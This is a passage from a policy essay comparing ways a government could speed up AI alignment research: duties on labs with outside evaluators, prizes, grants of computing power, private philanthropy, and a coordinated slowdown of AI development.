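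Even experienced people would usually have to wait for funding. Grants to existing groups typically take 6 to 12 months to arrive, so a programme announced in early 2027 might not start paying until the end of that year. That would also be too late if the fastest forecasts are right.

### What a government could do instead

A government could place requirements on the labs, which already have the models, the computing power and many of the researchers. Several American states require companies to publish their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger part. A law could require each lab to spend a minimum share of its computing power on alignment, or to let outside researchers test its systems. Such a law would cost taxpayers little and could take effect in less time than a new researcher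 needs to finish a doctorate.

Labs could meet a spending rule by relabelling product work, so somebody would have to inspect them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report what share of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. Those evaluators need the same skills as alignment researchers. Duties on labs would therefore increase demand for independent experts, and a public programme could help train them.

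Prizes cost nothing until somebody succeeds, and officials don't have to choose the right team in advance. They suit problems with a clear answer, such as a mathematical conjecture about how learning works. A prize for the best score on a safety benchmark would now probably go to whoever ran the most AI agents. A prize also doesn't pay a professor's students while they work, so it would attract few people who need a grant to switch.

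Grants of computing power would help academics who already have ideas and staff. Rosenblatt proposes reserving part of the computing power on federal land, which could supply a lot of it without a new annual budget. But he would reserve it for "capability-friendly" alignment research, which could exclude theory and inconvenient safety methods. A government could add computing power to existing grants within months, and it may matter more than extra staff as AI agents take over more of the experiments.

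Private philanthropy already has more money than any public alignment programme and can move faster, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant to Resolution. Charities find it harder to create permanent academic posts, change visa rules or make labs give outsiders access. Private funders can also work through a public programme, as OpenAI did when it gave money to the Alignment Project and let the government's experts help choose the recipients.

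| Measure | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Designation with earmarked money | Brings in academics and pays for their students | Slow, and easy to relabel for |
| Duties on labs | Reaches the best models and the people who use them | Needs skilled inspectors |
| Prizes | Reward solutions from unexpected people | Need a clear test of success |
| Computing grants | Let existing academics do larger experiments | Don't supply supervisors or good questions |
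| Private philanthropy | Funds new organisations quickly | Depends on AI share prices and a few grantmakers |

Slowing AI development would make all of these more useful, because researchers would have longer to finish their work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that having this option would be good for the world, and that the company would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A coordinated slowdown would need agreement between labs in several countries, and verifying it would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

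Campaigners therefore have to decide how to divide their money and effort between alignment and a slowdown. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) is an exchange between two forum writers who debated the choice in private, persuaded each other on many points and ended up much closer together. A government has less need to choose, since its research agencies can fund alignment while its diplomats negotiate a slowdown. If the diplomats won two extra years, many of the doctoral students who now look likely to arrive too late would arrive in time.
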